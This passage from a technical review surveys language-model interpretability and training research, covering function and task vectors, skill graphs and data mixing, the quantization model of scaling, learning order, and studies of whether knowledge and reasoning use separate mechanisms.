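Hendel, Geva and Globerson published a simpler method in the same year, which Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe and reuse in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. Hendel and colleagues record the whole residual stream after one layer, at the last token of a prompt with examples, and call this activation a task vector. They then overwrite the residual stream with the task vector at the same place in a prompt without examples. The two prompts end with different questions, so the task vector can't just carry over the answer. A function vector is a narrower kind of task vector, because it contains only the outputs of a few selected heads.

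Ilharco and colleagues had already used the name "task vector" for something else, a set of changes to a model's weights:

weight task vector = weights after fine-tuning − original weights

A weight task vector records how much each of a model's weights changes during fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.30 to 0.34, that weight's entry in the vector is 0.04. The vector has one entry per weight, often billions in total, whereas a function vector has only a few thousand numbers. Adding the weight task vector to the original weights reproduces the fine-tuned model, including any new ability it gained from the training. A function vector leaves the weights unchanged, so any ability it brings out depends on computations the model can already perform.

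### Performance without examples

Todd and colleagues tested function vectors on six simple tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French. The table gives average accuracy with and without the vector:

| Model | No examples | No examples, plus vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
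| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Selecting attention heads made a large difference. When the researchers instead added GPT-J's average residual stream from prompts with examples, the model's accuracy on prompts without examples reached only 9.5%.

The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "The word 'daily' means" with "every day" on its own, and with "tous les jours" when given the French vector.

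These accuracies count only questions that the model answers correctly after ten examples. GPT-J's 57.5% therefore means that the vector produces somewhat more than half of the correct answers that ten examples do. Todd and colleagues report similar results without this restriction. The restricted figure doesn't measure how much a model knows, since a model that knows 20 capitals and one that knows 190 could both score 57.5%.

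Function vectors work best in early and middle layers and lose most of their effect in late ones. Todd and colleagues infer that the vector triggers computations in later layers. If the vector performed the task by itself, its effect would depend less on those layers.

### Adding vectors

If a vector specifies a task, researchers might be able to specify a new task by adding vectors. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". To make a vector for the capital of the last country, they started with the vector for copying the last word, added the one for the capital of the first country, and subtracted the one for copying the first word. The answer should then be Paris. They compared this composed vector with one that they extracted directly from examples of the combined task. These are GPT-J's results, this time on all questions:

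| Task, applied to the last word in a list | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give its first letter as a capital | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Capitalise it | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Name the country's capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Name the company that makes the product | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Put it in the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Make it plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
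| Give its antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Translate it into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The composed vector did better than ten examples on three of the eight tasks. On capitals it nearly doubled the score, so GPT-J must have known many capitals that it failed to give after reading the examples. Its score with the examples was low partly because it failed to work out the task. GPT-J could clearly form plurals, but neither vector made it do so reliably, so a weak vector is poor evidence that a model lacks a skill.

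Todd and colleagues suggest that vector addition may depend on the model having separate mechanisms for selecting a word and transforming it, with a different vector triggering each.

### A task or a set of answers?

Todd and colleagues tested whether function vectors do even less than specify a task, by only making certain answers more likely. They found that the vectors contained more than a list of likely answers. Converted directly into tokens, the vector for capitals did give Moscow, Bangkok and Paris, and the one for plurals gave plural nouns. But when they constructed new vectors that matched the originals on the top 100 tokens, accuracy fell from 48% to 5% on antonyms and from 83% to 58% on capitals.

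Even so, some of the vectors' effect seems to depend on particular words. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. Without the vector, the models followed the new labels, but the vector's effect did not reverse to match them. The vector was apparently pushing the models partly towards a particular word, regardless of what that word now meant.

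The same study compared function vectors with other directions of equal length. In a Llama model, the correct function vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, and none of four other directions exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the correct vector had an effect of 0.54, but three of the other directions had larger effects, from 0.61 to 0.67. At least in the Qwen model, a successful intervention is therefore weak evidence that the vector specifies only one task.

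Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, distinguish task recognition (knowing the possible answers) from task learning (choosing the right one). If a model has to label film reviews "positive" or "negative", an attention head that raises the logits of both labels by 3 helps with task recognition, while one that raises the correct label's logit by 1 and lowers the other's by 1 helps with task learning. They scored every head in Llama 3 8B for each role and ablated the top 3% of each kind, using seven classification datasets.

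The share of answers that were permitted labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20% without the recognition heads, but by only about 10% without the learning heads. Removing the learning heads also lowered accuracy by about 30%. The first result partly follows from the method, since the researchers chose recognition heads for their effect on the labels. The second is more informative because it shows that a model can keep giving permitted labels after losing much of its ability to choose between them.

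Yang, Cho and Inoue also made task vectors from each set of heads. On classification without examples, vectors from the recognition heads raised accuracy to the level that examples produce, and vectors from the learning heads helped less. This is some of the best evidence that task vectors specify tasks. A vector that makes "positive" and "negative" more likely contains no judgment of the particular review, so the rest of the model must supply it. When the model had to write a review with a given sentiment, a task with no fixed list of answers, vectors from the learning heads worked better.

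### The same task from examples and instructions

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) found that function vectors extracted from examples and from instructions come mostly from different attention heads in the Llama models they tested. If a function vector were the skill itself, we might expect both kinds of prompt to produce much the same vector. They adapted the extraction procedure to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city" and compared the top 20 heads from each method. The two sets shared seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and four in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. This overlap is well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average.

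In most of the models, adding both vectors raised accuracy more than adding either one alone. Davidson and colleagues take this as a sign that the vectors carry complementary information, but adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models, so part of the benefit may come from adding a larger vector. The differences between the vectors don't show that the model has two antonym skills, because two different vectors could trigger the same later computation.

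Other heads respond more consistently across examples and instructions. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified "lexical task heads", whose outputs decode into words that describe the task. For antonyms, these words include "opposite" and "reverse". One head produces words for cities when the task is to name a capital, and words for companies when the task is to name a product's maker. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of a task's lexical heads were the same whether the prompt used examples or instructions. Most of these heads were not among the top 20 function-vector heads, so the model seems to represent a task in at least two ways.

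The definition of a lexical task head is loose. A head qualifies if, in at least 10% of prompts, one of its ten most likely words is on a list of task words. But patching the heads' outputs into prompts without examples restored performance by 10% to 90%, depending on the task.

Yang, Li and colleagues also found "retrieval heads", whose outputs decode into the answer, such as "Tokyo". Strengthening the lexical heads' outputs led more retrieval heads to produce the right answer. So for tasks like this, some heads identify what kind of fact to look up, and others retrieve it.

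### Where a task vector works

Task vectors also work only at certain places in a prompt. Li and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters to identify which of 14 tasks a prompt contained. Once the model had read an example, the probes were almost perfectly accurate at every formatting token they tested. But when the researchers transferred activations to prompts without examples, only those from the colon just before the answer worked reliably. Activations from other tokens restored almost no accuracy on most tasks. Information about the task is therefore present throughout the prompt, but a vector that can trigger the task mostly forms just before the answer.

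A vector may also cover only part of a task. When a prompt required several different operations, each on a different word, the vector from the final colon usually triggered only the first operation. Vectors for the later operations formed at the commas between the answers.

Two of the 14 tasks required counting, such as finding how many of three words were colours. The models counted much more accurately as they saw more examples, but task vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of that accuracy. Function vectors didn't fix this either, so no single vector of either kind fully reproduced the models' counting skill. Li and colleagues suggest that counting may depend on information spread over several tokens or layers.

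### Learned vectors

Researchers can also train a vector directly. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, left a model's weights unchanged and used gradient descent to find the vector that made correct answers most likely. The table shows average accuracy across seven tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, where eight examples without any vector gave slightly under 80%:

| Where the vector is added | Task vector (Hendel) | Function vector | Learned vector |
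|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, no examples | 38% | 37% | 83% |
| Fourth token, no examples | 2% | 3% | 78% |
| Last token, after eight examples | 56% | 75% | 85% |

These tests used the middle layer, which isn't necessarily the best place for a function vector, but the learned vectors also did better than the extracted ones at every other layer. An extracted vector can therefore be weak because of the extraction method, even if the model can do the task well. The extracted vectors even lowered accuracy when the prompt already had examples.

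A learned vector might contain more than the name of a task, since training can store new information in it, but a transfer test suggests that this information can be quite limited. Yang, Cho and colleagues trained a vector on SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on the other six tasks. It scored 46% on RTE, which asks the same kind of question and also uses the answers "true" and "false", and no more than 1.3% on the rest. The researchers count 46% as a partial success, but guessing between two answers would give about 50%. The vector seems to have transferred the labels but not the ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

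Learned vectors can be combined too. Yang, Cho and colleagues added a vector for English-to-French translation to one for turning masculine nouns into feminine ones. The sum made the model turn "actor" into "actrice" more reliably than a prompt with examples did.

Even a learned vector, optimised for the task, relies on other parts of the model, since most of its effect passes through attention heads in later layers. Disabling the 10% of those heads that responded most strongly to the vector hurt accuracy far more than disabling a random 10%.

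### Knowing which task to do and being able to do it

A model's score on a task can be written as a product:

score = P(does the right task) × P(right answer, given the right task)

Suppose model A does the right task 95% of the time and, when it does, answers correctly 60% of the time. Model B does the right task 60% of the time and, when it does, answers correctly 95% of the time. If neither model ever gets the right answer while doing the wrong task, both score 57%. A vector that specified the task perfectly would raise A's score to 60% and B's to 95%. B gains much more because it has more difficulty recognising the task. Measuring the models' skill would require knowing how often each answers correctly when it is doing the right task.

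Real models fail in both ways. Yang, Li and colleagues asked a model for the maker of the Bluesmobile, a car in the film *The Blues Brothers*. After an example that paired a North Korean missile with "North Korea", the model gave the car's country, "America", instead of its maker, Dodge. The prompt had activated the heads for a different task. Changing only the prompt also changed Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same antonyms by up to a factor of four. The model's knowledge of antonyms was the same each time, so it can't explain the difference.

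The balance is probably different on GSM8K. A word problem about Natalia's clips makes it fairly obvious what to do, so most of the variation between current models presumably comes from the second probability. A vector that meant "solve this arithmetic problem" would hardly help a model that couldn't divide 48 by 2.

### Does vector strength follow benchmark scores?

Within a single model, a stronger task representation often goes with better performance. Yang, Li and colleagues varied the number of examples in a prompt and found that in 14 of 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active lexical task heads or the strength of their outputs. But strengthening the heads too much can make the model fail at the task. When the researchers moderately strengthened the heads for "Python", the model switched from writing JavaScript to writing Python in 90% of cases, but when they strengthened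 them further, it just repeated the word "Python".

The size of a vector may not predict its effect. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) examined vectors for 50 behaviours, made by comparing activations from positive and negative examples. The distance between the two sets of activations had no meaningful relationship with how well the vector changed the model's behaviour. These behaviours were traits rather than benchmark tasks, so the finding may not apply to function vectors.

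*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compares function vectors with task scores more directly, across 12 tasks and six models. Function vectors worked best on tasks the model could already do without examples or a vector. The correlation between accuracy with the vector and accuracy without it ranged from 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model. The paper concludes that function vectors redirect existing capabilities and don't add new ones.

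That conclusion fits the other evidence, but the correlation supports it less than it seems to. Adding a vector almost never lowered average accuracy on a task, so a model that already scored 80% would almost certainly score at least 80% with the vector. This alone creates some correlation between the two scores. The gain over the original score would better measure what the vector adds. The sample is also only twelve tasks per model, so the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.72 runs from about 0.25 to 0.92.

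Testing whether vector strength explains benchmark scores would require comparing models. Researchers could measure the strength of a task's vector in several dozen models on one set of questions, then see whether it predicts their scores on another set. They would need to control for scale, since larger models might have both stronger vectors and better scores. They would also need to record how often each model attempts the right task, separately from how often it then succeeds. The studies of lexical heads and of the 12 tasks look for correlations within each model, across numbers of examples or across tasks, and such correlations may not hold between models.

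## Can skills be defined by the order in which a model learns them?

Factors, circuits and function vectors all describe a model after training. Some researchers instead define skills by what happens during training, such as which kinds of text help a model learn other kinds, or which abilities appear first. Abilities appear in a fairly regular order, though it depends partly on the training data. Attempts to discover the skills automatically have had limited success.

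### Skill graphs

In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) define a skill as a unit of behaviour with its own data, where training a model on some of the data lowers its loss on the rest. Loss measures prediction error, and it is higher when the model gives the right next token a lower probability. Writing questions in Spanish and predicting the text of tax court rulings both count as skills.

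Skill A is a prerequisite of skill B if a model can learn B from an even mixture of A's and B's data using no more examples in total than it would need from B's data alone. Suppose a model needs 10,000 examples of Spanish question writing to reach a certain loss on that skill. If it can reach the same loss with 5,000 of those examples and 5,000 examples of English question writing, then the English skill is a prerequisite of the Spanish one. A skill graph has an edge from each prerequisite to the skill it helps teach.

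Calling skill A a "prerequisite" of skill B is too strong, because a model may be able to learn B without A, and two skills can each be a prerequisite of the other. In three-digit addition, a model learned the ones digit in 32% fewer steps when it also trained on the tens digit, although the ones digit of a sum doesn't depend on the tens. An edge from A to B shows that training on A helps the model learn B, but the model may not learn A first.

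Chen and colleagues find the edges by training a model on each skill alone and on each pair. With 23 skills, this takes 23 + 253 = 276 runs. A method that uses less compute trains briefly on each skill and draws an edge to any other skill whose loss falls. This is a weaker test, since data for skill A might lower the loss on skill B while being much less useful than more data for B.

Their algorithm, Skill-It, then chooses the training mixture in rounds:

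share of skill i ∝ exp(η Σⱼ AᵢⱼLⱼ)

Lⱼ is the current loss on skill j, Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the edge from i to j, and η controls how sharply the mixture reacts. (The full version adds up losses from several recent rounds.) Suppose English question writing has an edge of strength 1 to itself and one of strength 0.5 to Spanish question writing, Spanish has only an edge of strength 1 to itself, and η is 1. When both losses are 2, the exponents are 3 for English and 2 for Spanish, so English gets 73% of the data. When the losses fall to 0.2 for English and 1.6 for Spanish, the exponents are 1.0 and 1.6, and English gets 35%.

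The table compares training on two mixtures with training on the target skill alone. In the first row, the model must follow a chain of statements such as "r is 1, y is not r, b is not y" and give the value of the third variable.

| Target skill | Even mixture with helpful skills | Skill-It |
|---|---|---|
| Third variable in a chain | 35.9% fewer steps | 38.1% fewer steps |
| Ones digit of a sum | 32% fewer steps | 59% fewer steps |
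| Spanish question writing | 4.1% lower loss | 5.3% lower loss |
| Detecting a writer's stance | 11% lower loss | 13.6% lower loss |

Except for the ones digit, most of the gain comes from choosing helpful skills, and changing the mixture during training adds little. Skill-It reached a 3.2% lower loss than random sampling when the goal was to learn all 23 categories of an instruction dataset.

Chen and colleagues also continued pretraining a 3-billion-parameter model on web pages, books and code. The model reached higher accuracy after 1 billion tokens of Skill-It's mixture than after 3 billion tokens of an evenly split mixture. Skill-It's mixture stayed fixed during training, so the result supports using a graph to choose data but isn't evidence about the order in which a model learns skills.

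### Problems with recovering the graph

A person must first divide the data into skills, and divisions that look sensible often fail. When Chen and colleagues grouped one dataset by type of instruction, 97.4% of the possible edges were present, meaning that nearly every group helped with every other. When they grouped legal texts by source, only 3.9% of the edges were present. Task categories in the instruction dataset gave a more useful middle value of 42.7%.

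They also tried to recover the five variable-chain skills without labels. Clustering the examples by their embeddings (vectors that represent a text's content) was at most 39% accurate, while clustering them by how their losses changed over ten training runs was 61% accurate. The loss changes therefore contained information about the skills that the embeddings lacked, but not enough to identify the skills reliably.

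Later projects still rely on judgment. *MASS* (2025), which uses a skill graph to select mathematical training data, criticises Skill-It's skills as general and designed by people. *CurLL* (2025) has a language model predict which school skills depend on which, and acknowledges mistakes such as an edge from a later-stage English skill to an earlier-stage science skill. Training experiments would have to confirm such predictions about learning.

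A fixed graph may also become inaccurate as training proceeds. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which shares its first author with Skill-It, compared methods for mixing sources such as GitHub code and Wikipedia. No existing method, including Skill-It, consistently beat an even mixture across six combinations of sources. The methods' basic equations fitted the losses well, but their estimates of how much one source helps another were often wrong. Skill-It measures these effects before the main run. The paper's new method, which re-estimates them during training, beat the even mixture on all six combinations, though by a small margin.

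### Does the order of the data matter?

*Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (Choi, Sung and colleagues, 2026) tested order more directly. Its controller, LogFloor, is designed to bring every skill up to a set level with as few tokens as possible by giving the most data to the skills furthest below their levels. On simple reading puzzles, LogFloor took 56.2% fewer tokens than an even mixture. Skill-It took 7.8% more, but it had no information about the target levels.

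They then recorded the sequence of mixtures from a 70-million-parameter model and replayed it on a 12-billion-parameter model, after three rounds of ordinary training to find the right starting point. All eight large runs reached their targets, using 39.4% fewer tokens in total. Across six pairs of model sizes, replaying the sequence saved 51.0% on average, while a fixed mixture based on the same sequence saved 42.3%. So most of the benefit on these puzzles came from the proportions in the mixtures rather than their order. On academic subjects from MMLU, however, reversing the sequence or averaging it into a fixed mixture removed most of the saving.

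### Skills as quanta

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that models learn indivisible units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill, and a model either has it or doesn't. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and the frequencies with which predictions use them follow a power law:

pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

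Here pₖ is the share of tokens whose prediction uses the kth quantum. If α is 1, the second quantum is used a quarter as often as the first, and the tenth a hundredth as often.

Suppose predicting each token requires one quantum, and the loss on that token is 1 bit if the model has learned the quantum and 3 bits if it hasn't. After the model learns the first quantum, 39% of tokens still require one it hasn't learned, so the average loss is 1 + 2 × 0.39 = 1.78 bits. After ten quanta, that share falls to 5.8% and the loss to 1.12 bits. After a hundred, the share is 0.6% and the loss is 1.012 bits. The avoidable loss, meaning the amount above 1 bit, falls almost tenfold between ten quanta and a hundred, from 0.116 to 0.012 bits.

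After a model has learned n quanta, or individual skills, its avoidable loss is roughly proportional to n^−α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, this loss also follows a power law in model size. Average loss can therefore fall smoothly even though each skill appears suddenly.

Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, and their average loss followed a power law.

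### Finding quanta in a language model

To look for quanta in real text, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. When two tokens have gradients that point in similar directions, similar changes to the weights would improve both predictions, which suggests that the model uses similar mechanisms for both. They grouped the tokens into 400 clusters by the similarity of their gradients. In most clusters, the model predicted the same token each time, usually for a coherent reason, but one cluster contained continuations of number sequences with many different answers.

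The cluster sizes give only weak support to the theory. Loss in the Pythia models falls with an exponent of 0.083, or about 17% for each tenfold increase in parameters, so cluster sizes should fall with a slope of −1.083. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is consistent with any loss exponent from 0.04 to 0.44.

The clustering also assigns each token to one quantum, but loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, which in this theory means several quanta contribute. Michaud and colleagues call the one-quantum assumption unrealistic and say their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns is discrete. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) also derives power laws, but suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model usually underestimates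 how quickly loss falls with more training steps. A smooth loss curve alone is therefore poor evidence for quanta.

### Frequency and difficulty

The original model treats quanta as independent, so only frequency determines their order. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add difficulty:

time to learn ∝ conditional complexity / demand

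Demand is the share of examples that need a skill, and conditional complexity is how hard the skill is to learn given what the model has already learned. As an invented example, suppose a basic skill has a complexity of 1 and a demand of 1, and an advanced skill that builds on it has a complexity of 3 for a model that hasn't learned the basic one. If the advanced skill has a demand of 1.1, it would take 2.7 units of time to learn from scratch, compared with 1 for the basic skill, so the model learns the basic skill first. If the advanced skill has a demand of 5, it would take 0.6 units, so the model learns it directly.

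Minniti and colleagues observed such a reversal in small networks trained on logical functions. When questions about the advanced function were 1.1 times as common as questions about the basic one, the networks learned the basic functions first. When they were five times as common, the networks learned most of the advanced functions first. The functions were the same in both cases, so the order in which they are learned can't be a property of the skills alone.

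Minniti and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer to turn digits into English number names and extracted 13 candidate units from its checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). A replacement model built from these units chose the same next word as the original 84.7% of the time. They have not yet tried the method on a large language model or shown that the units recur when they repeat the training.

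### A common order across language models

Large language models seem to learn simple tasks in much the same order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 tasks and recorded when each model first exceeded 80% accuracy on each. Across 45 pairs of models, the average rank correlation between the orders was 0.81. The models learned to copy text early, then to change letter case, then to change word forms, then to translate.

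This agreement may largely reflect task difficulty. The correlations fell substantially when Liu and colleagues instead recorded the point at which a model reached a given fraction of its own best score. Tasks that a model never mastered were also tied for last place, and some were too hard for almost every model, which should raise the correlations.

Liu and colleagues also built tasks out of simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than its parts. In the other 22, it appeared before at least one of them. The more common order partly follows from the 80% accuracy threshold. If a model gets one step right 90% of the time and the other 85%, and its errors are independent, it gets both right 76.5% of the time. It would therefore pass the threshold on each step before passing it on the combination, even if learning the steps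 didn't help it learn the combination.

The paper also linked learning order to the model's internal representations. Tasks with similar function vectors tended to have similar learning curves, and the similarity between vectors predicted the curves of held-out combined tasks with an average R² of 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because R² here is a squared correlation and most learning curves rise, so even an unrelated task's curve might score fairly well.

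Circuit studies can test whether the parts of a mechanism appear in the order their dependencies require. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that the parts appeared in this order in OLMo-2 models, which first copied repeated labels, then learned to withhold an answer when no label recurred, and later retrieved labels by category. The 1-billion-parameter model never reached the last stage. Pythia-1.4B performed at chance throughout, so it gave no evidence for or against this order.

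### Grafting a skill

Comparing a model before and after a short period of training is another way to isolate what it learned. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, on each of 13 tasks such as judging sentiment. They then looked for a few weights whose new values would be enough to reproduce the improvement:

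grafted weights = original weights + mask × (fine-tuned weights − original weights)

The difference in brackets is the weight task vector, and the mask is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for all others. Optimisation found masks that selected at most 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) and kept over 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Masks of the same size that selected the weights that changed most during fine-tuning did much worse. In models trained on several tasks together, the masks for different tasks hardly overlapped, though those for related tasks overlapped more.

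A graft contains what fine-tuning added and relies on the original model for everything else. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the weights outside the mask to zero instead of their original values, even a mask with 90% of the weights captured no skill. Small grafts also failed after fine-tuning with AdamW, a common training algorithm, unless the researchers added a penalty that discouraged changes to the weights. Some training methods may therefore spread the same new skill over many more weights than others.

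### Learning order, factors and mechanisms

If models all learn tasks in the same order, that alone could produce benchmark factors. Suppose that 90% of the models in a table have learned task A, 80% have learned B and 10% have learned C, and that no model learns a later task before an earlier one. If models score 1 on tasks they have learned and 0 on the rest, A and B correlate at 0.67, B and C at 0.17, and A and C at 0.11. All the correlations are positive, as with a general factor, and tasks that models learn at similar stages correlate most. This fits Kearns's finding that his three main factors begin to rise at different model sizes. The quantization model goes further by making performance depend only on how many quanta a model has learned.

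Training experiments can also distinguish between two explanations of the general factor, which ablation cannot do. One is van der Maas and colleagues' mutualism model, and the other is that separate mechanisms each improve with more compute. Training on one skill would help with the others only under mutualism. The edges of a skill graph measure this kind of help, so they would also be evidence on whether Epoch AI's "deep" or "contingent" world is closer to the truth.

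The connection with skills located inside the model is weaker. Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as a module inside the model, but they found their clusters from gradients and did not test them by disabling parts of the model. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) found that skills often don't correspond neatly to components that researchers can remove. It also found that networks sometimes need broad training to learn a narrow skill, because the skill depends on others. A network might need those other skills only while it is learning, or it might still rely on them after training. Ablating the trained network could show whether it still relies on them, but not whether it needed them to learn the narrow skill.

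## Are knowledge and reasoning separate mechanisms inside language models?

The evidence so far doesn't show a clean division between knowledge and reasoning, although researchers have found partly separate mechanisms for narrower skills such as grammar, arithmetic and one-step logic. This matters for benchmark factors because researchers often name them "knowledge" or "reasoning".

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) defines knowledge retrieval as recalling relevant facts or concepts with little or no transformation, and reasoning as deriving something from the available information through steps such as calculation, comparison or inference. Naming the capital of France is retrieval, while solving a word problem about how many clips Natalia sold is mostly reasoning, since the problem supplies the numbers. Many questions require both. For example, a model answering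 a medical question may have to recall what a drug does and then infer which patient shouldn't take it.

If knowledge and reasoning were separate mechanisms, disabling the parts of a model that retrieve facts would lower its scores on factual questions but not on reasoning problems that supply all the facts. Disabling the parts used for reasoning would lower its scores on those problems but not on factual questions.

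### Neurons for four kinds of task

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test of this sort on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The task categories come from neuroscience, where language, formal reasoning, and reasoning about the physical world and about other people engage largely different brain networks. Of the 46 tasks, 8 tested language, 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 tested physical reasoning and 9 tested social reasoning.

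Each task consisted of minimal pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. In one social task, Ali has just won a competition in one prompt and lost it in the other, and the task is to state how Ali feels. Han and colleagues used attribution patching to score every feed-forward neuron, then kept the top 0.1% for each task, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

Two tasks from the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. For tasks with 2,000 neurons each, that is about 457 shared neurons within a domain and 117 across domains. Two random sets of that size would share about two, so even tasks from different domains overlap far more than expected by chance. When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups matched the four domains well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 (0 is chance and 1 is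 a perfect match).

They then disabled one task's neurons while the model did another task, by patching in activations from the other prompt in the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Domain that the neurons came from | Drop on other tasks in that domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
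|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning accounts for two thirds of the same-domain comparisons, and many of its tasks are closely related, such as adding numbers written as digits and adding numbers written as words. If each domain were weighted equally, the average drop would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9. For social reasoning, the difference between the two columns was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

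The size of the effect also depends on the method. The replacement activations come from a prompt with a different answer, so they push the model towards a mistake. When Han and colleagues instead set the neurons to zero in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, scores fell by 6.2 points rather than 32.9 on formal tasks, and by 3.7 rather than 14.9 on physical tasks. Scores in other domains still fell by less than a point. The neurons matter more for their own domain, but the model can often answer correctly without them.

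The domains also look less separate when the analysis includes more neurons. With the top 5% for each task, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Chance alone would produce an overlap of only 2.6% for sets this large. In Qwen2.5-32B, disabling the top 5% for a task lowered scores by 43 points on tasks in the same domain and 17 points on tasks in other domains. The most important neurons are therefore fairly specific to a domain, while many of the less important ones are used in several.

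Vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain the four groups, even though social tasks mention people and feelings while physical tasks mention objects and materials. Han and colleagues repeated the grouping using the similarity of the prompts, and the best of four similarity measures matched the domains with an index of only 0.39. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which failed nearly all the reasoning questions. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning.

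However, the study didn't test whether reasoning is separate from knowledge. It had no domain for factual knowledge, and some of its tasks depend on facts. For example, predicting that charcoal will absorb a flashlight's beam and a steel blade will reflect it requires facts about both materials. The "physical reasoning" neurons might retrieve such facts, draw inferences from them or do both. The study does give good evidence that formal and physical tasks rely on partly different neurons, which makes a single reasoning mechanism doubtful.

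### Language and arithmetic

In a smaller study, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) found edge circuits for ten tasks in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The circuit for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" was rather different from the one for writing the same expression in words, whereas calculating with digits and calculating with number words had similar circuits. The circuit seems to depend more on what the model has to do with the prompt than on the symbols in it.

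Kisako and colleagues also compared two tasks that seem to require similar structural analysis. One was to find the part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, and the other was to find the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. The model's circuit for each task performed poorly on the other. The researchers conclude that arithmetic and language are largely separate, but they warn that low overlap doesn't prove independence.

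The ten tasks included altered versions of GSM8K problems, whose circuits fell between those for calculating and those for converting expressions into words or digits. But the models had to answer without writing out their working and got at most 37% of these problems right, so the circuits may be weak evidence of how a model solves word problems correctly.

These results fit with Christ and colleagues' finding that removing mathematics-specific weights ruined GSM8K performance but largely spared general knowledge. The team didn't test whether removing the weights for general knowledge would leave mathematical performance intact.

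### A few directions for logic

*Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026) directly compared one kind of reasoning with factual questions. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B had to judge whether short arguments were valid. For example, a model reads that if a desk is cool then it is pink, and that the desk is pink. It doesn't follow that the desk is cool, since it could be pink for another reason.

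The researchers looked for the smallest set of directions in the residual stream that would preserve these judgments. At one layer, and at every token position, they replaced each activation h with

μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation on unrelated text, and the columns of U are the directions to keep. If an activation is (3, 4), the average is (1, 1) and U contains only the first axis, the new activation is (3, 1), because the first number stays the same and the average replaces the second. Removing that direction instead gives (1, 4). Kean and Boix-Adsera trained U to keep the model's answers as close as possible to its normal ones.

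Removing two directions out of 4,096 at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen, or one out of 3,840 at layer 21 of 48 in Gemma, cut average accuracy on three sets of arguments from between 97% and 99% to about 50%, which is chance. One set used new kinds of wording and another used nonsense words, so the directions aren't tied to particular phrases. Removing them hardly changed accuracy on factual questions from MMLU, on remembering a list of words or on multiplication. When the researchers kept only these directions, the models could still judge arguments but failed at the other tasks.

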